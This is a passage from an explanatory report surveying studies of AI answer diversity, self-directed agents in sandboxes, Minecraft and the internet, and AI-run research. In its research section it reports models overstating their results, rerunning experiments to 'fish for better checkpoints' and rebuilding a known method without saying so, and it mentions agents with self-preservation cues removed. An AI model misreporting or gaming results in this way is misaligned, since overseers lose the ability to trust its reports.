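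However, preference training can't be the whole explanation. Parikh tested versions of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from successive stages of its training. The share of its answers that matched the other models' favorites was 23% at the start, 54% after fine-tuning on example conversations, 58% after preference training and 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But even before fine-tuning, the model gave the favorite a higher probability than the other most popular answers in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a preference that the model had already picked up from its training text.

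Preference training appears to matter more for longer answers. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, another open model, and found that the embedding distance between their answers fell from 0.252 to 0.172 during preference training, and then only to 0.164 during reinforcement learning.

Later training can also restore variety. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share the same original training. One gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories. The other, which had further training and used a new reinforcement learning method, did so in 7.

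### What increases variety, and what does it cost?

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, keeping a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one increased the variety of answers most. With this method, three leading models of the time produced about as many distinct answers as eight people did, and two of them had higher usefulness scores than the people. Rewording the question or telling the model to be original helped only a little.

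Schaeffer and colleagues got larger effects from rewording, at least on some measures. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling images nearly tripled the number of directions in which the embeddings varied. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the labeling model couldn't assign to any idea also roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

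Asking models for something unusual can just replace one set of common answers with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for a fruit, they named 4 different fruits. Asking for an unusual fruit raised that number to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it picks words according to its own probabilities. Yu and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased a measure of variety in wording from 0.18 to 0.35, but lowered a reward model's quality score from 0.114 to 0.084.

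Preference training that favors unusual answers among the good ones worked better. It raised the variety score to 0.32 and left quality at 0.114. Ordinary preference training raised quality to 0.126 without changing the variety score, so developers who train for variety in this way give up that improvement in quality.

Another method, described in *CreativityNeuro* (2026), edits a model's weights directly. In a task that asks for unrelated words, each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its answers on average before the edit. The method cut that share by about 10 percentage points.

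### How reliable are these scores?

Automatic judges agree with people only moderately well. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier on 100 pairs of answers and report an accuracy of 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix. Either way, the classifier misjudged at least a fifth of the pairs, so small differences between models' counts may mean little. Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning. The correlation with these ratings was 0.42 for embeddings of whole answers and 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching.

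Judging quality is harder still, because people disagree about it. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from language models and reward models. The correlation was noticeably weaker for answers of similar quality and for answers that people disagreed about. Any imperfect judge would show some of this drop, since small errors matter more when the answers are close in quality. But a judge on an open-answer task has to choose between good answers. If its scores consistently favor one of several equally good answers, training on them will make the others rarer.

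Scores also depend on wording and settings. Models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for a gemstone, but a smaller group of models gave that answer 88% of the time when Parikh asked for "a precious stone". WizardLM-2 was one of the less conventional models at the normal temperature, but became the most conventional when Parikh requested a temperature of 0. That request made no difference for 47 of the 105 models, so researchers can't always control this setting. Of 25 models that can answer with or without a reasoning step, 22 were more conventional with it.

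The right human comparison depends on what is being studied. One person asked ten times for the best car will probably repeat the same answer, and that wouldn't show a lack of imagination. If the concern is that millions of users will receive the same ideas, the better comparison is with a large and varied population. The available comparison groups are narrow. The group for *NoveltyBench* was eight people at one institution, and the group for the census was American students from about 2004. A broader population would probably give more varied answers, so these comparisons may understate the gap between models and people.

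A better test of a model's inventiveness would compare it with one person asked for ten different ideas, and would let the model see its earlier answers, as the person can. Good human data are also becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered answers online but discarded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### From varied answers to continued discovery

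Repetition could slow discovery by wasting attempts. If developers ran millions of copies of a model and every copy produced the same two or three ideas about a problem, most of the copies would add little. Developers could give each copy a different starting point or a record of what the others have tried. Showing models their earlier answers has worked, which suggests that this would help. A model's most common answer is therefore poor evidence of the limits of what it can produce.

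A high variety score would not show that a model can keep discovering things either. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in terms of a sequence of artifacts, but ten separate answers to the same prompt have no meaningful order. Shuffling them would not change the number of distinct answers, the effective number or the average similarity. These measures therefore can't detect whether one idea made another possible, as a stepping stone does.

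Some of the creativity in a model's answer may also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that how creative a model's output is depends strongly on how creative the prompt is, and that vague requests tend to produce generic answers. They suspect that transformative creativity will be visible only if agents begin to do things like invent a new style of art or a new way of programming. To look for that, researchers have to let a model build on its own earlier work without telling it what to make.

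## What do language model agents do when they choose their own tasks?

Several research groups have given language models open-goal tasks, in which the model decides what to pursue and when it is done. The model usually runs in a loop in which a program describes the situation, the model replies with an action, such as reading a file or running code, and the program carries it out and reports the result. The model has no memory between sessions, so it keeps notes in files and reads them at the start of the next. The instruction includes no specific task and may be only "Do what you want."

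Because self-chosen tasks have no answer key, researchers have sorted transcripts into types, counted how often agents produce anything, tested agents afterwards, or measured how much of a small world the agents discovered.

### Calculators and prime checkers

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Each run had four steps:

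1. The agent reads its saved notes and any message from a user.
2. It writes down a task for itself.
3. It plans, runs code and looks at the output, repeating this until it has finished.
4. It saves whatever it wants to keep for later runs.

The agent was very good at solving the tasks it set itself, but the tasks were dull. Over several runs on its own, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in the model's training data.

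Poor note-taking caused some of the repetition. If the agent didn't record that it had done a task, or saved the result without the task, it often chose the same task again. Its choices were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the actions and the outcome together. When a user suggested something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. It also ignored the files around it unless the prompt encouraged it to look, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly.

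Nachkov and colleagues studied one small model and judged it by reading what it did, without scoring anything. They think nobody had trained it to come up with tasks. If so, its weakness at this is not very surprising.

### Projects, experiments and philosophy

Larger models do more varied things. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time, three times each. A run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the model wrote a private note that started the next one. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

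| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 started from a known programming method for finding good routes, which imitates how ants follow scent trails to food. It proposed adding trails that repel ants from bad routes, worked out the mathematics for a case with two paths, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the steps in text and identified four bugs. In a run of the second type, Gemini wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, then decided to predict only the general kind of action in future.

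The o3 run is a small example of an agent building on its own earlier work. But the set-up probably encouraged the philosophizing. Szeider told each model in the prompt that it existed in cycles and had memories that lasted between them, and gave it little else to investigate. Szeider also used a temperature of 0.2 or lower for every model with a listed setting, which tends to make repeated runs more alike (although Grok 4 ran at 0 and was the only model to show all three patterns). The results are decent evidence that models differ, but three short runs can't show that any of them has a fixed character, or how long it would keep producing new ideas.

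### Reading the files and doing nothing

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) created four folders of realistic records for agents to work on, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing tables. Each folder contained problems that an attentive worker could deal with, such as overdue decisions and gaps in the data. Ten models, mostly small or fairly old, had up to 50 turns per run.

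When the prompt gave no task, agents read the records in 96.9% of the 1,800 runs, but they produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In about 80% of runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit, often rereading files. Only 9.3% of runs ended with files that contained checkable content and no errors. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86% of runs, though they had read the records in only half.

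The agents may have done so little for reasons other than a lack of ideas. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. An assistant that waits for instructions before changing a hospital's records may be doing what its developers intended.

Producing more isn't necessarily better. Apertus-8B produced something most often, in 90% of its runs, but in more than half of them it wrote only filler. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an accurate file most often, in 37% of its runs, but in another 13% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

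### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and the agents could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw things. The island reset every hour, but each agent kept its notes. If an agent stopped, a program told it to continue.

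The agents climbed hills, stacked towers, set up the cubes as bowling pins and tested the island's physics. One agent discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, a secret feature the designers had built in. This discovery was a stepping stone to a later project, in which the agent spelled its name, "EKO", with 31 cubes, more than twice as many as it had started with.

Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground, which the designers hadn't known. One of these agents guessed that the block inherits the thrower's speed, predicted that throwing while falling would have the opposite effect, and confirmed it. Agents also reached some false conclusions. One decided that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air.

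Cloos and colleagues tested whether any of this was useful by giving the experienced agents four one-hour tests and comparing them with 13 new agents that had the same model and prompt but empty notes. When the task was to build five-block towers, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with 2 of the new agents. Experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest peak, compared with 3.5 for new agents. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower, and two of them did worse than every new agent.

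Much of this comes from the agents' notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its other scores stayed about the same. Another agent had wrongly concluded that it should stack blocks by throwing them instead of placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted this belief from its notes.

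These tests show that the agents learned something from 30 hours without an assigned task, but the comparison was with agents that had no experience. Agents that spent the 30 hours on assigned building tasks might have learned more, so the tests don't show that choosing one's own goals is better than being given them.

It is also unclear how long the agents would have kept finding new things. The agent that spelled its name spent the second half of its run laying out a different pattern every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. Another drew a new figure in 25 consecutive sessions. These patterns are varied, but making an octagon doesn't obviously make anything else possible. The island may have limited the agents, since it is small and everything they built disappeared each hour. POET and AdA also slowed down as their worlds ran out of new challenges.

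### Minecraft

Minecraft is a much larger world, in which players gather materials, make tools and build whatever they like. Voyager, from 2023, was an early and influential language model agent for the game. One part proposed the next task, another wrote code to carry it out, and a third checked whether the code had worked. Voyager saved successful programs in a library of skills and reused them later.

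*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate part that proposes tasks. Each agent sets its own goal every morning and writes down what it has learned at the end of the day. Agents work in groups of three, each in its own copy of the world, but they share general lessons and working programs.

They ran 30 agents for 30 game days, and compared them with agents that had no lasting memory and with their own versions of Voyager and Echo, a system that invents new tasks by analogy with old ones. All of them used the same language model:

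| System | Made diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Entered the Nether | Average deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKAGE | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 16.2 |
| No lasting memory | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 27.9 |
| Echo | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 73.6 |
| Voyager | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 228.9 |

Only agents with OpenKAGE reached the Nether, a separate and more dangerous region. Getting there takes a long series of steps, because players need a diamond pickaxe to mine obsidian, a very hard rock, and must then build a portal frame from it.

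Sharing probably helped. When an agent used a saved program, another agent had written it more than 60% of the time. Without sharing, only two agents obtained obsidian and one entered the Nether, though with such small numbers the difference could easily be luck. Memory and sharing didn't improve every result. On hy4-preview, another of the four language models tested, the number of agents that made diamond tools fell from 29 without lasting memory to 13 with OpenKAGE. On Kimi-K3, a third model, it fell from 15 to 10.

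The agents' prompt also gave them some direction, telling them to survive, explore, build and keep upgrading. The route from wood to diamonds to the Nether is part of the game's design, and players have described it in many online guides, so the models probably knew it already. Yuan and colleagues say that they measured milestones, not novelty. Their results are good evidence that agents can pursue long projects without a daily assignment, but not that they can discover things nobody has thought of.

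*MineExplorer* (2026) tries to remove this advantage by leaving out tasks that depend mainly on specialized knowledge of Minecraft. It assigns the remaining tasks to agents, so it doesn't test how they choose goals. It concludes that open-world exploration is still far from solved, and that larger models and extra reasoning don't automatically improve it.

### Twelve weeks on the internet

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had no assigned task, but each had a monthly budget, and every call to its language model cost money. An agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

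This gave them a strong reason to save and earn money. At first, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself "sami" and rewrote the file that described who it was. The agents also posted in large quantities and got little response, then switched to fewer, more distinctive posts and to building relationships. The group eventually earned its first money from outside.

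Agents based on language models can evidently stay active for weeks and change their approach when something fails, but it is much harder to say why. People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures, and kept adding tools during the run, often because the agents had asked for them. People had also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues describe the project as a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment.

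### How much do prompts, memory and tools explain?

Whether the prompt contains a task makes a large difference, as the jump from 18.7% to 86% shows. Smaller changes to the prompt may matter much less. Kozachek and Srivastava also tried "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the ten models produced something in 19% of these runs, compared with 17% when the prompt didn't mention files. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs, but also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. It had replaced Claude Sonnet 4, so its behavior may be due more to the change of model than to the new prompt.

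A prompt can also give an agent a personality. The island agents had a file describing who they were, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, but the one-hour tests compared only agents that had the file. Some of the enthusiasm in the transcripts may therefore come from the model playing a curious character.

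Whether an agent can build on its earlier work depends largely on its memory. The small Qwen agent repeated tasks it had forgotten, and the island agents lost skills when researchers deleted their notes. In Minecraft, none of the 30 agents obtained obsidian when Yuan and colleagues removed either the private memories or the general lessons. However, Yuan and colleagues caution that ten runs per version are too few to show which part of the system matters most.

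An agent's tools and surroundings limit what it can choose to do, but a richer environment doesn't guarantee more activity. Kozachek and Srivastava compared folders of records with a nearly empty workspace and found that agents produced something about equally often overall, in 18.7% of runs with the records and 16.0% without them. Some individual models changed much more, in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% without records to 32.2% with them, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%.

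Models with the same prompt, memory and tools still behave very differently. In the folders of records, the share of runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus-8B. On the island, a language model judge gave Claude Opus 4.7 a playfulness score about five times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. So something about the models themselves must matter, and much of it presumably comes from training.

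### Can training make agents explore?

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration more directly by giving agents up to 100 free steps in each of three text worlds, which involved household objects, science experiments and crafting. The prompt told the agents to explore systematically, so the test measures their ability to explore rather than whether they would choose to.

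For each world, the researchers used the game's internal data to list its places, important objects and possible actions. An agent's coverage is the share of this list that it finds. If a house has 40 items on its list and the agent finds 10, its coverage is 25%. The agent then summarized what it had learned, and a fixed Qwen3-4B agent used the summary while attempting tasks in the same world:

| Model that explored | Average coverage | Change in later success, in percentage points |
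|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Exploring first helped only when it was fairly thorough. A poor summary was slightly worse than none. Reinforcement learning on tasks made both small models explore less, and the trained Qwen2.5-7B typically stopped after about ten of its 100 steps. In one bedroom, a model trained only on tasks looked around once and then reported that it was done.

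Ye and colleagues then changed the training so that one in six practice runs had no task and rewarded the model for coverage. In the same bedroom, a model trained this way covered 87% of the list in 49 steps. The mixed training also improved performance on tasks. Qwen3-4B succeeded at 73.9% of tasks after training on tasks alone, and exploring first didn't help. After the mixed training, it succeeded at 77.2%, or 79.5% if it explored first. It also did better when the researchers moved objects around or changed how the objects worked.

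Weak exploration doesn't look like a fixed limit of language models. Claude Opus 4.5 found most of what there was to find, and a modest change in training helped much smaller models explore. Training models only on problems they were given may have caused part of the weakness.

But the reward for coverage depends on a complete list of what there is to find, so exploring becomes close to solving a problem that someone else has set. The agent learns to explore thoroughly, but not to recognize which findings deserve sustained work. Nachkov and colleagues want to train agents to choose tasks that build towards larger goals, and see no reason why this couldn't be learned from experience. To train this by reinforcement learning, they would still need a verifier that could judge the agent's choice of tasks.

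## How well does AI do open-ended research?

Researchers judge each other's choice of problems as well as their answers, so research has something close to the verifier that an agent with a free month lacks. Research is also the activity most relevant to the claim about superintelligence, which is mainly about making discoveries. In any project, somebody has to choose a question, decide what would count as an answer, and do the work. AI systems have become extremely good at doing the work in some fields, but there is much less evidence that they can do the first two.

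### Conjectures that people had already stated

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The first version had 17 million lines of Lean code, and a later one had 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed both versions with computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

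AI can clearly help to solve posed problems of the greatest difficulty. Whether the proof introduced new concepts is a separate question, and Lean can't answer it, because it checks only that each step follows. The number of lines is no guide either, since the later version proves the same thing in less than half a percent of the length. Mathematicians have to work through the argument and see whether its ideas help with anything else. (This is a case of the verifier gap, because the value of a new concept may appear only when people reuse it.)

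The proof also establishes the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the one Riemann studied. The method is therefore fairly general, but it could still consist of known parts. If the decisive idea was the overall approach, Claude may have contributed less to it than to the execution, since Alpöge was guiding the approach at that stage. Mullainathan thinks the earlier disproof of Erdős's conjecture mixed new ideas with known ones.

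OpenAI had shown in October how broad this ability is. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them (about 9%). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

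Before the model started on any of these problems, people had already done part of the research by choosing the question. Almost any string of mathematical symbols can be turned into a question, but nearly all such questions are trivial or pointless. If people still discuss a conjecture after decades, somebody usually had good reason to think it was important and possibly true.

If solving stated problems becomes cheap, good problems may become scarcer than solutions, because someone would still have to choose which problems to solve. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a batch of proofs that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. The researchers imagine that almost anyone could then produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts for a few dollars.

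### Research with a given aim

Outside mathematics, researchers often know what they want to improve and how to measure it, but not how to improve it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better method of post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

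Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access. It had to think of a method, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch scored the result as a share of SDPO's improvement over a strong older method. For example, if the older method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of the improvement.

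GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%. It achieved 35% on a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and the 15% comes from comparing scores after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models described their work as more successful and original than it was. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, so random variation looked like progress. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Agents sometimes exploit faulty checkers instead of solving the task, so people have to verify such research line by line, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

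Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither fully matched the original. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more favorable result. It is designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it programs. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks are in areas such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single GPU.

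They also recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience, who attempted the tasks with the same programmer and budget but without AI help in designing experiments. A model's score on a task, the compute multiplier, is the GPU time that the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the GPU time the model needed. If the human attempt took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

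The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically take about 17 hours to match what the expert did in 40. The multiplier is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A person's attempt cost far more than one by Opus 5.5 ($9,123 compared with $282), mostly because of salaries. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

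Final results have improved much more slowly. Models' final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how much computing the models used, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models have mainly become quicker at matching an expert's final result.

AI models still make some mistakes that good experimenters avoid. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much their scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. But Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold.

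### Nobody invented anything, including the people

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how new the methods were. They had a language model with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: several known parts, put together in a way that the literature doesn't contain.
- Modified: a known part with a change to its structure.
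- Invented: at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments used an invented method, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including those that failed. Better runs contained more composed and modified methods. Modified methods were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of the human experts' submissions were invented either: 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models' lack of inventions is therefore not strong evidence that language models only recombine what they know. The tasks apparently reward skillful use of known methods, and 40 hours on one GPU may not be enough for anyone to develop a new one. The test can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing things, but it does show that a model can currently beat experts at this kind of research without inventing anything.

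### Why the results differ

The standard of comparison explains much of these results. Epoch compared its agents with a finished method that had worked well enough to publish, and only a small share of what researchers try gets published. A human team that had to invent something as good as SDPO on demand, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet, might well fail too. The experts in *TasteVal* didn't have the advantage that a published method has, since each had only a few days and couldn't pick a problem on which they had already succeeded.

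The scores also measure different things. A model gets a high compute multiplier by reaching an expert's result quickly, even if it never gets much further. To do well on Epoch's test, a model had to improve greatly on a method that was already strong and presumably already included the familiar improvements.

The models also differed. Opus 5.5 is newer than both models in Epoch's main test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This might partly explain why Fable 5 failed, but it wouldn't explain Sol's low score.

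*TasteVal* gives models a separate programmer, but this seems not to inflate their scores much. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do its own programming too, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it had help, a difference well within the margin of error.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up research inside the company, using its researchers' daily work instead of a fixed test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished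 models for users.

These success rates are hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They may choose tasks that agents are good at, which would raise the rate, or harder tasks as agents improve, which would lower it. Either way, a person has already decided that the task is worth doing. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In November, OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

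### A question without a score

All of these agents had a number to improve. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn changed four of their tasks so that the model didn't know how its work would be scored and saw no scores along the way. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human experts could still see their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often made them from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data and got poor predictions.

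Kirgis and colleagues went further and removed the score. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an AI agent the main question of each paper and had it write its own paper. An author of the original then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. This method, which they call a shadow evaluation, let them test the agent on real, difficult questions whose answers weren't on the internet.

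One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for analyzing tables is receiving data unlike the data it learned from. Both are open-answer tasks, since people supplied the question but the agent had to decide what evidence would answer it. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credits for GPUs. The authors gave these grades:

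| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The authors' main objections were to the experiments and the conclusions the agent drew from them, not to originality, which was the agent's best grade on the first paper. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example". Both papers were also hard to read and over the page limit.

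The engineering went much better. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Engineering had been a serious obstacle not long before. In the spring of 2026, Ai2 (2026) found that its best agent could turn a research idea into working code and a report without a mistake in only 3% of tasks, although it often completed 60% to 70% of the steps. These figures are consistent, since an agent that gets each step right 65% of the time would complete eight independent steps in a row about 3% of the time.

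### How good hypotheses turned into bad papers

Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to what they had first tried themselves. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped a hypothesis as soon as one test went badly. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The other agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, abandoned them all, and spent much of the remaining 110 hours supporting a negative result.

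Dropping ideas after one small test could waste good ones. Suppose six ideas all work, but a small test reveals this only 30% of the time. An agent that tests each idea once and drops the failures will discard about four of the six on average, and has a 12% chance of discarding them all. Kirgis and colleagues say that the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down, so weak tests removed the best ideas first. The small tests were much like the deceptive scores that Lehman and Stanley described.

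The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and in fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later did, including the hand-picked data. But they listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents treated both in much the same way, usually by adding caveats or claiming less. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started again, and both finished with more than half of their money for model calls unspent.

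Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same question themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents also could not report failure, which probably encouraged the negative papers. But the faults were not subtle, and a rerun of the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. That agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose.

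It is also hard to say why the agents fell short. Kirgis and colleagues say the agents lacked judgment and creative problem-solving, but some of their coauthors think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief. The difference matters for the claim that superintelligence requires open-endedness, because if the agents mainly need to run larger tests and abandon fewer ideas, ordinary training might fix that. Pilot runs in which the model did no extended reasoning produced worse papers, which gives this view some support. The results are already somewhat old, because the tests used models from the middle of 2026.

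### Can AI choose the question?

A system that keeps making discoveries indefinitely would also have to find its own questions. Early studies of this ability had people rate research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 natural language processing researchers write ideas or review them without knowing whether each came from a person or a language model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

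The model's ideas lost their advantage when researchers carried them out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either the model or a human. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper, which other experts then reviewed. Scores fell for both groups of ideas, but they fell much more for the model's, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

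A reviewer who sees only a proposal has to guess whether it will work, and a proposal can seem novel because sensible researchers have avoided the idea. The experts who wrote proposals may have left out ideas they expected to fail. Ratings of ideas alone, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence about the ability to choose good problems. The model dates from 2024, though, and the newest models might avoid more of the bad ideas.

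Several groups returned to the question in 2026, each using a different standard. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. A model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give. All the proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the test measures how well a model recognizes the better of two AI-written ideas.

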